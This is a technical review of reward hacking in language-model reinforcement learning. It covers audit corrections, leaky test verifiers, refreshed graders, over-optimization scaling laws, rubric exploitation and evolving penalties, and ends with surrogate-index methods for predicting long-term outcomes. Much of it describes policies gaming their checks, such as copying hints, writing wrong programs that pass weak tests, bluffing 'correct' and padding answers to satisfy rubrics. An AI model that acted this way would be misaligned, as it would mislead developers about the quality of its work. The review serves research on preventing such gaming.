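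3. **Control.** Suppose a method is meant to make hacks rarer without making correct answers rarer. In the first world, it has to reduce programs that round down and preserve those that round up. In the second, it has to do the opposite. It makes the same update in both, so it fails in at least one.

The third limit applies to the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, because the penalty is the same in every world. The penalty does limit how far the probability of a hack can move. If the drift, measured as KL divergence, is 0.02, that probability can't have changed by more than 10 percentage points. This is useful if the starting model rarely hacks, but the penalty can also limit how much the model improves.

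The proofs rule out a guarantee based on the verifier's verdicts alone, but a method may still work on a particular task. An engineer who reads "round 50 cents up" in the prompt can tell which programs are wrong, and another language model might be able to as well. Both use knowledge of the task that the verdicts don't contain, as does the discriminator that Damani and colleagues trained on examples.

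### Correcting training with audits

An audit supplies some of the missing knowledge. One audited program that rounds 50 cents down is enough to tell the first world from the second. The simplest way to use audits is to make each update also lower the probability of the hacks they have found. A correction of strength λ is equivalent to giving an audited hack a reward of 1 − λ instead of 1. Setting λ to 1 cancels the reward, and a higher value gives the hack a lower reward than a rejected answer.

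Hacks and correct answers share parameters, though, so this penalty can make correct answers rarer too. Moya and colleagues therefore propose *projected audit correction*, which removes any part of the correction that would change the acceptance rate. At that moment, acceptance grows exactly as fast as it would have without the correction. Accepted answers are either hacks or correct, so whatever probability the correction takes from hacks goes to correct answers. If g is the gradient of the reward, p_H = pq is the probability of a hack, and P⊥ removes the part of a direction that lies along g, the correction is

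$$u=-\lambda P_\perp\nabla p_H$$

and hacks become rarer when

$$\lambda\lVert P_\perp\nabla p_H\rVert^2>\nabla p_H\cdot g$$

The left side is the strength of the correction, and the right side is the strength of the verifier's push towards hacks. If the only way to reduce hacks is to reduce acceptance, P⊥ removes the entire correction, so no value of λ is high enough.

The guarantee also requires the audits to cover every hack the model might write. If they do, and the correction stays strong enough throughout, the hacked share eventually settles below about D/(4λκ), where D is the greatest pressure towards hacks during training and κ measures how effective the correction is. With D = 0.4 and λκ = 1, this bound is about 10%.

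In the language-model experiment, the researchers audited each accepted answer with a probability of 100%, 50% or 25%. The table shows the averages over five runs on test prompts:

| Training | Share audited | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Verifier only | – | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Simple correction | 100% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Projected correction | 100% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
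| Simple correction | 50% | 97.2% | 1.9% |
| Projected correction | 50% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| Simple correction | 25% | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Projected correction | 25% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

The projected correction used 72 audits per run when a quarter of accepted answers were audited, and 293 when all of them were. The simple correction's final result was at least as good in every row, but the projected correction improved faster. With full auditing, 85.0% of answers were correct after five rounds, compared with 65.6% for the simple correction.

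The task was unusually well suited to audits. The main hack was copying the hint, which looks much the same on every prompt, so auditing one copied hint was informative about the others. The model had also learned to solve the task properly before it learned to cheat, so the correction only had to restore that skill.

### When audits are few

Auditing a quarter of accepted answers would be impractical in a large run. DeepSeek's run produced about 5.3 million answers. If the verifier accepted half of them, a quarter of those would be about 666,000 audits. At an hour each, the audits would take one person more than 300 working years.

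Random audits can give the right correction on average if each hack found is weighted to account for those missed. When each answer has a 25% chance of being audited, each hack found counts four times. But a single update can be badly off. If 6 of the 16 answers in a batch are hacks, auditing at 25% misses all six in 18% of batches. Auditing at 1% misses all six in 94% of batches, and each hack it does catch counts a hundred times.

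Choosing a fixed set of answers to audit is riskier, because hacks outside the set never get checked. When Moya and colleagues tried this with a small neural network on the bandit task, the probability of hacks stayed high when the set was small and fell almost to zero when it covered everything. A small set helps only if reducing the audited hacks also reduces the unaudited ones.

Which errors an audit finds may therefore matter more than how many. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted one wrong answer to each. When the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem, training reduced the hacked share from about 13% to 2.5%. When it was the same for every problem, the hacked share ended at 16% on average, with wide variation between runs. The model uses the same parameters for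 all the problems, so when the verifier rejects a wrong answer on one problem, that answer also becomes less likely on problems where the verifier accepts it. This can't happen if the verifier accepts the answer on every problem.

Li and colleagues then gave the verifier both kinds of error and compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors. Removing the shared wrong answer led to 98.7% accuracy, and removing the scattered wrong answers led to 90.9%. Tripling the learning rate widened the gap to 38 points. When the wrong answers were scattered, a penalty for drift strong enough to keep the hacked share at its starting level reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

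Errors in real test suites may be mostly scattered. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or about a hundred automatically generated ones. After 400 updates, the model trained on the original tests scored only 0.2 points lower on new tasks than the one trained on the generated tests, and the share of wrong programs among its rewarded answers had not risen. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the wrong programs were specific to each task, whereas a trick that works on every prompt, such as copying a hint, can spread. They haven't tested this explanation on language models. Zhang warns that errors might grow in larger models or longer runs.

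Some auditing can happen before training. Zhang took 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the stricter ones. This count predicted well which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports that an early check of several deliberately weakened verifiers predicted which of four outcomes training would produce. An early audit can be as slow as necessary without delaying any update, but it can miss hacks that appear only during training.

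### Late audits and mistaken auditors

A late audit, like any late reward, applies to the output of an older policy. The correction is proportional to how likely the current model is to produce the audited hacks, so if the model has switched to a different hack, audits of the old one hardly affect it. Moya and colleagues warn that a correction can weaken or reverse as the policy changes, but they didn't test any delay.

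Their own results suggest that delay could be a serious problem. Hacks went from 56% to 98% of accepted answers in 20 rounds. At DeepSeek's pace, 20 updates take 23 minutes, so an audit that took a day would arrive about 1,250 updates late. By then there may be few correct answers left to reinforce. If only 2.2% of answers are correct, a group of eight contains a correct one just 16% of the time. The developer could return to a saved copy of the model and train it again using the audits, but this would mean repeating the run. It could also use the late audits to retrain a fast grader.

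Moya and colleagues also assume that auditors never make mistakes, but the effect of random mistakes follows from their equations. If an auditor misses a share m of hacks and wrongly flags a share f of correct answers, the projected correction keeps its direction, but its strength is multiplied by 1 − m − f. An auditor who misses 20% of hacks and wrongly flags 10% of correct answers would reduce the correction to 70% of its full strength, and the developer could compensate by raising λ.

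The simple correction is more vulnerable, because every false alarm penalizes a correct answer. With λ = 6, the value in the bandit experiments, an auditor who marked 20% of correct answers as wrong would reduce their average reward from 1 to −0.2. Training would then favour rejected answers, which earn 0. Projection might therefore be more useful with human auditors than it was with perfect labels.

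However, auditors' mistakes are often not random. Wen and colleagues' raters, for instance, often accepted wrong programs that were hard to read. If auditors catch obvious hacks and miss subtle ones, the correction could shift the model towards the subtle ones. Automatic auditors make mistakes too. Zhang examined the rewarded programs that had failed the stricter tests and found that only about 48% were definitely wrong. A developer who used those tests as an auditor would have penalized many programs without good evidence of a fault.

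### Paying more for answers that a checker can confirm

Sometimes a developer knows in advance which answers the verifier can't check, and can adjust the rewards instead of auditing. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies a model that has to say whether a program is correct. If the model answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, and a checker can confirm this by running the program. Tests can't prove that a program is correct, so the model is rewarded whenever it answers "correct", even if the program is buggy.

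Let b be the reward for answering "correct", r the reward for a confirmed bug, and v the chance that the model's attempt to show a bug succeeds. On a buggy program, an honest attempt earns vr on average and bluffing with "correct" earns b, so the model should stay honest if vr/b is above 1. With v = 0.77, r has to be at least 1.3 times b. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on logic puzzles, code and school mathematics, using models with up to 3.8 billion parameters. No run that started above the threshold ended in near-constant bluffing.

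Some runs that started just below the threshold recovered because the model got better at honest attempts. In the logic puzzles, all four runs that started at a ratio of 0.95 recovered. Four other runs gave random rewards for honest attempts, with the same average reward at the start, and all of them ended in bluffing because random rewards gave the model no incentive to improve.

Runs just above the threshold often got worse before they got better, because as the model learned to call correct programs correct, it started calling buggy ones correct too, much as leakage carries over from correct answers to hacks. Raising the reward for bugs avoids this early decline, but the reward can be raised too far. At a ratio of 3, both code models ended up calling about half of the correct programs buggy.

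## Refreshing a fast grader with scarce expert feedback

Some work, such as short stories and research plans, has no verifier to audit. An expert can judge it but can't read every output, so developers train against a fast grader that imitates the expert. The policy gradually learns to exploit the grader's errors. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried to prevent this by updating the grader several times during training with expert feedback on the policy's latest outputs. They used a fraction of the usual number of expert judgements and got most or all of the improvement from training on the expert's own scores. However, their expert was a language model that answered immediately.

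### Measuring over-optimization

Researchers knew about over-optimization long before anyone measured it carefully. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made it measurable by replacing people with a large reward model. They treated this model's score, the *gold reward*, as the true quality. They used the model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized a policy against each small model and tracked both scores. The small model's score kept climbing, while the gold reward rose and then fell.

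They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n*, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Roughly, α describes how quickly optimization improves quality, and β describes how strongly over-optimization counteracts that improvement. With α = 1 and β = 0.3, the gold reward for best-of-n peaks at d = 1.67, which corresponds to choosing from about 43 answers. Choosing from about 180,000 would be no better than taking the first answer.

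Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which don't train a separate reward model.

Penalizing drift from the starting policy didn't help in these experiments. At any given distance from that policy, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty only acted like early stopping. Larger reward models and more labels helped. But reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times didn't work as well as having four times as many.

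Collecting more labels before training has sharply diminishing returns, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They model answers as having normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so the comparisons can't help a policy do better than picking the best of those. If every answer in the data is relevant to the new prompt, the average gain is at most

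$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2M)}$$

A thousand comparisons allow a gain of up to 3.9 standard deviations, and a million allow up to 5.4. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best gold reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest grader, growth in proportion to log M fitted the results about equally well.

The bound assumes that someone chooses the comparisons without knowing anything about the quality of the answers. Refreshing a grader breaks this assumption, because the new labels concern answers from a policy that has already improved. Gao and colleagues had calculated what this might achieve. If training covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, adding up the stages gives

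$$R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 10, training against a single reward model leaves the policy 1.5 points worse than it started. Using two reward models in succession improves it by 2.0 points, and using four improves it by 5.4. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as useful for the changed policy as the first was for the original one. Gao and colleagues did not test this assumption, and whether it holds depends on how the grader is updated.

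### Ye and Benton's loop

Ye and Benton start with a language model as the grader and repeat four steps:

1. Train the policy against the grader.
2. Stop when the expert's scores start to fall, even if the grader's are still rising.
3. Collect written feedback from the expert on the policy's latest outputs.
4. Use this feedback to update the grader, then continue training.

They tested the loop on two tasks. In one, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus 4.1 played the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment, and Claude Opus 4.5 played the expert. Each time, the expert wrote a detailed critique and then gave a score from 0 to 100. The grader was built from the same model as the policy, so it was about as capable, and new information about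 quality could come only from the expert. Moonshot, by contrast, had used checkable tasks to keep Kimi K2's self-critic accurate.

To see how much was achievable, Ye and Benton also trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 expert judgements. The average score rose by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then express every other result as the *performance gap recovered*:

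$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{score after training}-\text{starting score}}{\text{best score from direct training}-\text{starting score}}$$

A method that raised story scores by 19.5 points would have a PGR of 50%. The "best score" is partly a judgement call, because Ye and Benton chose by hand when to stop training on the expert's scores. Longer training made the outputs lose their variety.

Ye and Benton updated the grader in two ways. The first was to change its prompt. The expert model compared ten of its own critiques with the grader's and wrote a *rubric*, a list of criteria with instructions for scoring each one. They generated several rubrics, kept the three that agreed best with the expert on other outputs, and averaged their scores. After every 50 training steps, the expert scored about 100 outputs. If the expert's average score had dropped by more than a standard deviation, they wrote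 new rubrics.

The second way was to fine-tune the grader to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores. These graders were harder to exploit, so Ye and Benton refreshed them at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps instead of waiting for the expert's scores to fall.

| Grader | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Experiment plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Never refreshed | 8% | 39% |
| Updated through its prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
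| Fine-tuned on fewer samples | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on more samples | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

The reductions are relative to training directly on the expert's scores. Even the result for the grader that was never refreshed relied on the expert, because Ye and Benton used the expert's scores to find the best point to stop.

For Haiku, the rubrics showed no sign of improving on the original prompt. Each method was run only once or twice, so the difference between 35% and 39% means little. Perhaps Haiku was already a decent judge of experiment plans, and a rubric added little. Fine-tuning closed the rest of the gap.

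For stories, nearly all of the gain came from the first set of rubrics rather than from later updates. That contradicts the assumption in Gao and colleagues' calculation, at least for a grader that changes only through its prompt. Showing the grader a few of the expert's critiques as examples mostly worked worse than giving it a rubric. One version, with separate examples for each story topic, matched the rubrics on stories but brought no improvement on plans.

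Most of the expert's work in the prompt-based runs went into checking the grader rather than teaching it. A rubric needed only ten critiques, but choosing among the story rubrics took 800 scored outputs. Ye and Benton chose the rubrics whose scores correlated best with the expert's, because for a small update the change in the expert's average score is roughly

$$\Delta J_{\text{expert}}\approx\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{expert}}\,A_{\text{grader}}\big]$$

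Here η is the size of the update, R is the expert's score for an output, and A is how far the grader's score is above or below its average for the same prompt. If the grader tends to give higher scores to the outputs that the expert also scores higher, training against it should help. The correlation was useful for comparing similar graders, but it overstated how much training would help. In some later rounds it was positive while the expert's scores were falling.

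### Why written feedback worked better than scores

Suppose the expert gives a story 62 out of 100. The score doesn't show whether the problem was a clichéd ending or a muddled plot, and if the weak stories in the grader's training data also happen to be short, the grader may learn to reward length. A critique that quotes the clichéd line rules out that mistake and gives the grader a specific flaw to look for in other stories.

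Ye and Benton trained one grader on the expert's scores alone, using as many samples as for the fine-tuned grader that recovered the whole gap. The policy over-optimized against it within 200 steps in every round. Each refresh restored the grader's agreement with the expert, but the agreement soon disappeared again. Another grader learned from the critiques without the scores and did as well as one given both. It recovered about 80% of the gap from the same small number of samples. That would be convenient for human experts, who could write comments without rating everything on a consistent scale.

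But the score-only grader differed from the other fine-tuned graders in two ways. It learned only from the expert's scores, and it scored each story without first writing a critique. Some of its weakness may come from skipping the critique rather than from the missing feedback. Testing a grader that wrote its own critiques but learned only from the expert's scores would separate the two explanations.

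Earlier work also found that written feedback is effective even in small amounts, although it applied this feedback to the policy and not to a grader. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, 2024) matched PPO on summarization with 20% of the samples. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* used a small amount of human-written feedback to improve summaries and programs.

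Feedback also has to suit the model that receives it. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) trained a critic whose comments help another model revise its writing. Larger critics wrote comments that looked better on their own, but on average those comments improved the revisions little more than smaller critics' comments did. A critic with 8 billion parameters, rewarded when the writing model followed its advice and fixed the intended weakness, beat a critic with 120 billion parameters that lacked this training. Retraining the smaller critic as the writing model changed helped further. A language model supplied the critic's rewards throughout, so the results show that keeping a critic up to date is useful, but not that the critic stays close to human judgement.

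### Why the damage is hard to undo

Ye and Benton checked for over-optimization so often because they found it difficult to reverse. Fresh feedback improves the grader, but by then the policy has changed too. After 350 steps of training on stories, graders with updated prompts generally agreed with the expert less than the original graders had at the start. The grader's scores were also close to their maximum, so good and bad stories differed little in score.

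The training algorithm adds to the problem because it rewards an output only for being better than others written for the same prompt. If 98% of a policy's stories share a flaw, 85% of groups of eight consist entirely of flawed stories. An updated grader may give all eight lower scores, but subtracting the group's average cancels the penalty, so the group provides no training signal about the flaw. If only half the stories had the flaw, nearly every group would contain stories with and without it.

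Some failures also came suddenly. In one run, small updates had looked harmless until the stories became extremely long and switched between languages, and the expert's scores dropped sharply.

Restarting from the original policy works better than repairing the over-optimized one. Ye and Benton restarted training from the original policy with graders from different rounds of the story experiment. The grader from the first round, which had seen only the original policy's stories, didn't recover the full gap, but those from the second and third rounds did. All of them agreed with the expert about equally well on stories like the original policy's, but the later graders stayed in agreement for longer as the new policy changed. Outputs from an over-optimized policy are therefore useful for training a grader even when the policy isn't worth saving, though restarting means repeating the training.

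### What a rubric leaves out

Many developers give each prompt its own rubric. A language model verifier decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is usually those criteria's share of the total weight. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied how policies exploit this setup in medicine and science. The researchers trained the same small model with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models, not used in training, then checked the answers.

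They looked at the criteria that the verifier had started to credit since the previous check and measured how many of these the whole panel rejected:

| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Much of the policy's apparent improvement with the weak verifier was therefore false credit. The verifiers made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit to answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, implied a claim without stating it, or merely addressed the right general topic.

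A better verifier can't make up for a criterion missing from the rubric. For example, a rubric for a question about a child's fever might give 5 points for recommending fluids, 3 for explaining when to see a doctor and 2 for mentioning a medicine. A short, accurate answer that leaves out the medicine scores 0.8. A rambling answer that covers all three but adds that antibiotics cure viral infections scores 1, even if the verifier makes no mistakes.

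Something like this happened in the medical run with the strong verifier. The panel's models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

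Overall quality still fell less than half as much with the strong verifier as with the weak one. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to the rubrics, where 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something and only 8.6% rewarded being correct or avoiding a fault. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. Their evidence is a correlation, and they trained only once in each condition. Changing the balance of the rubrics and training again would be a better test.

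They also propose a way to decide when to stop that takes little compute. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and they measure how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's reward peaked, whereas the weak verifier's reward kept rising until the end or nearly the end. The measure could save scarce expert checks, but it can't guarantee that the answers are good, because Moya and colleagues' theorem shows that such a guarantee needs external correctness labels. It would probably also miss any fault that the rubric doesn't cover.

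*Rubric Dropout* (2026) suggests leaving out 30% or 50% of the criteria during training, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit a fixed list. With models of up to 8 billion parameters, this improved a stronger judge's scores outside the training domain and kept the outputs more varied, without measurably reducing performance within the domain. However, it doesn't add criteria that were missing from the original list.

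### Penalties that change during training

Another approach is to add missing criteria once the policy's outputs show what they should be. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward model fixed and adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent outputs, looks for suspicious patterns in the ones the reward model scores highly, and may propose one new penalty. A smaller model checks every new output against the current list. The reward is the reward model's score minus 0.5 for each listed behaviour the output shows. A reply that scores 1.2 but shows two of the behaviours gets 0.2, less than a reply that scores 0.6 and shows none. The system drops a penalty once no output triggers it.

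They tested the method, called Dynalize, on mental-health counselling and story writing, with separate benchmarks to estimate real quality:

| Training | Counselling: best → late in training | Stories: best → late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 → 3.39 | 58.9 → 56.0 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 → 3.84 | 62.1 → 60.8 |

Training on the reward model alone gave higher reward-model scores but worse results on both benchmarks. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Neither habit would matter in a single output, so a grader that reads one output at a time is unlikely to penalise either one. The model that writes the penalties reads many outputs together, so it can easily spot repetition.

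Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs to its original 30,000, each contrasting a reply that triggered no penalty with one that did. When they trained a policy on the new reward model, quality again rose and then fell, and the policy exploited mostly different behaviours.

The result suggests that removing a reward model's known errors leaves others that the policy can exploit. It is weaker evidence against refreshing a grader, because the repair differed from Ye and Benton's. It happened only once, and the new reward model still produced only a score. No expert judged the new pairs. The preferred replies were ones that the old reward model had already rated highly, so its other errors could carry over.

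Evolving penalties can miss problems too. They respond only after a behaviour appears, so "Okay" spread just as fast under Dynalize until a penalty covered it. A wrong dose in a single reply may go unpenalised because it forms no pattern, and so may a falsehood that the penalty-writing model treats as true. The model that wrote the penalties also judged the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured Dynalize. Kimi K3, a judge model from a different company, gave the same ranking, but no clinician compared the final policies.

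### A quick model in the expert's place

Ye and Benton's experiments tested whether a policy can learn from few expert judgements. They didn't test what happens when the expert is wrong, because the expert's scores both guided training and measured the result. If Opus 4.1 overrates a certain kind of melancholy ending, a policy that learns to write such endings gets credit for closing the gap. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their set-up, which doesn't measure any difference between what labellers choose and what they want.

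Human experts would probably also be less consistent. When Opus 4.1 scored the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of only 4 or 5 points. Baldo and colleagues point out that psychiatrists agree poorly when they rate language models' replies, even with a shared rubric. Random disagreement would mainly increase the number of judgements needed, but a bias that most experts share would pass into the grader, and every refresh would reinforce it.

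Delay might be easier to manage. The cheapest fine-tuning schedule for Haiku used 3,000 expert samples at the start and 1,500 at each refresh, with 250 training steps in between. If each critique took an hour, ten experts working 40 hours a week would need seven and a half weeks for the first batch and almost four weeks for each later one. Training could pause while they worked, so their feedback would still apply to the current policy. Four refreshes would take about 15 weeks, whereas waiting 30 days for feedback on each of 1,000 updates would take about 82 years.

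Pausing is practical only because the expert reads a plan and gives an opinion. Nobody ran the experiments that Haiku planned. Running them to find out which plans lead to useful results could take months, and even a careful expert critique is a prediction of that outcome.

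## Predicting a late outcome from early signals: recommender systems and surrogates

Like an expert, a statistical model can learn to predict late outcomes from many past cases whose outcomes are known. Doctors have long used early measurements to predict late outcomes. They may judge a cancer drug by whether tumours shrink, years before anyone knows whether patients live longer. An early measurement used this way is called a *surrogate*. Surrogates can save years of waiting, and Spotify uses them to recommend podcasts to hundreds of millions of people. They can also badly mislead, as a trial of heart drugs showed in the late 1980s.

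### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction. Their method needs two sets of data. The old data contain the early measurements and the late outcome. The new data come from an experiment and show who received a treatment and what the early measurements were, but the late outcome is still years away. From the old data, researchers learn the average late outcome Y for people with early measurements s and background x:

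$$\mu(s,x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S=s,\,X=x]$$

This is the *surrogate index*. The researchers calculate it for everyone in the experiment, and the difference in its average between the treated and untreated groups is the predicted long-term effect. Suppose each extra point in mathematics goes with $200 more in yearly earnings, and each extra point in reading with $300. If smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, the predicted effect on earnings is $1,400 a year.

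The experiment must assign the treatment randomly, or as good as randomly. The prediction also depends on *surrogacy* and *comparability*. Surrogacy means that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early measurements, so once these are known, knowing who was treated doesn't improve the prediction. Comparability means that the relation between the early measurements and the late outcome is the same in the experiment as in the old data.

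Suppose a podcast service wants to predict how many of the next 60 days a person will listen to a show. In its old data, people who came back on the second day listened on an average of 20 days, and those who didn't listened on 2. A new version of the first episode raises the share who come back from 30% to 50%. The index, which is the predicted average number of listening days, rises from 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 2 = 7.4 to 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 2 = 11.

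The prediction is right if the extra people who return like the show as much as earlier returners did. But if the new version ends on a cliffhanger, the extra 20% may come back only to hear how it is resolved. If they listen on 3 days in all, the true average is 7.6 days. Surrogacy then fails because returning on the second day no longer predicts the same amount of listening for both versions. Comparability can fail even when surrogacy holds. If the show has switched from daily to weekly instalments since the old data were collected, people who return might listen on only 8 days, whichever version they heard.

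| | Old version | New version | True gain | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 7.4 days | 11.0 days | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Cliffhanger (surrogacy fails) | 7.4 days | 7.6 days | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| Weekly instalments (comparability fails) | 3.8 days | 5.0 days | 1.2 | 3.6 |

A second measurement, such as listening in the second week, would have caught the cliffhanger. This is the main reason for combining several surrogates.

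Surrogacy can also fail when an unmeasured factor affects both the early and the late outcome, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains. People with a lot of free time may listen more in the first week and also stay with the service longer. Reminders can increase first-week listening, but they don't give anyone more free time, so the index overstates their long-term effect. In the worst case, early engagement rises while retention falls, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the index designed to handle such unmeasured factors.

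### Nine years of employment from eighteen months of data

In the published version of their paper, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) test the index on a randomized trial of a programme that helped welfare recipients in Riverside, California, to find work. Earlier researchers had followed the 5,445 participants for nine years, so the index's estimate could be checked against the actual effect, a rise of 6.4 percentage points in the average employment rate over that time. Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's late outcomes and learned the index from 13,725 people at three other Californian sites.

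| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

With six quarters of data, the index came close to the true effect. The average effect over those quarters was nearly twice as large, because the programme helped most at the beginning. Companies often use this simpler estimate, which is the short-run effect on a metric, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, calls it an "autosurrogate".

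Athey and colleagues could also check the two conditions, because they had the late outcomes. With one quarter of early data, surrogacy clearly failed, because among people with the same early record, those in the programme later had an employment rate about 5 points higher. With six quarters, the remaining difference was too small to detect. Comparability failed even with six quarters, since people in Riverside did about one point worse than people elsewhere with the same early record. The estimate may still have been good because a gap that is the same for treated and untreated people cancels out when one group's result is subtracted from the other's.

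Researchers who are still waiting for the late outcome can't run these checks, because neither of their datasets contains both the treatment and the outcome. They wouldn't have known that six quarters were enough and one was not. The estimate also depends heavily on assuming surrogacy. Without that assumption, the same six quarters of data are consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building a library of surrogates that have matched long-term results in earlier studies. Their own test was fairly easy, because the other three sites had run versions of the same programme.

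The index was designed for treatments that end, such as job assistance. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* extends the approach to treatments that stay in place, as product changes usually do.

### Recommending podcasts that people keep listening to

Recommender systems usually learn from immediate responses such as clicks. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe how Spotify moved to a longer-term measure for podcasts. For a show that a person hasn't tried, the system multiplies the chance that they will try it by the number of days they would then listen to it over the next 60. A show with a 10% chance of being tried and 3 days of listening scores 0.3. One with a 5% chance and 12 days scores 0.6, so the system ranks it higher even though fewer people will try it. In one A/B test, the new method increased listening time from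 recommendations by 81% over 60 days among the users affected.

The method relies on its own version of surrogacy, the assumption that a recommendation affects later listening to a show only through the person's listening history with that show. Someone who finds a show on the home screen should therefore go on to listen as much as someone who searched for it, and Maystre and colleagues report that A/B tests support this. They also assume that recommending one show doesn't affect listening to others, which they admit is probably false, since a bad recommendation might make someone close the app.

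They accept that error because a single recommendation has a tiny effect on a person's total listening, which varies a lot. They compare the problem to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects lifetime health. In illustrative experiments, predicting each show's listening separately cut the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000. A larger A/B test also found improvements across the whole app, so the gains were not all taken from other listening.

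However, the system had to wait 60 days to learn how many days people listen to a new show. Until then, it gave every new show the same default value.

### Updating the estimate every day

*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) removes most of this wait by using each day of listening as it comes in. Its model learns from older shows how much listening varies between shows on each of the 60 days, and how closely one day's listening is related to another's. This gives an initial estimate for a new show, with a range of uncertainty. People who discovered the show ten days ago supply ten days of data, and people who discovered it yesterday supply one. The model uses all of these data to update the estimate daily.

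A simplified version with one early measurement shows how the update works. Let R be the show's average number of listening days out of 60, and e its average over the first ten days. If both are normally distributed across shows, with means μ, standard deviations σ and correlation ρ, the new estimate and its remaining standard deviation are:

$$\hat R=\mu_R+\rho\,\sigma_R\,\frac{e-\mu_E}{\sigma_E}\qquad\qquad \sigma_{\text{left}}=\sigma_R\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

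Suppose older shows averaged 10 days out of 60, with a standard deviation of 4, and 3 days out of the first ten, with a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between the two figures is 0.8. A new show that averages 4 days out of its first ten is one standard deviation above average, so its 60-day estimate is 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 13.2 days, and the uncertainty falls from 4 days to 2.4. By day 30 the correlation might be 0.95. If the show is then only half a standard deviation above average, the estimate drops to 11.9 days and the uncertainty to 1.2. On day 60 the correlation is 1, and the measured result replaces the prediction.

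These figures are for a show with many listeners. If the show has only nine, and individual listeners' totals for the first ten days have a standard deviation of 3, chance causes as much variation in the show's average as real differences between shows do. The model then counts only half of the show's lead, which lowers the first estimate from 13.2 to 11.6.

Unlike the surrogate index, this method doesn't require the early data to capture the whole effect. Weak early signals make its predictions less certain. But it requires new shows to resemble the old ones, which is a form of comparability.

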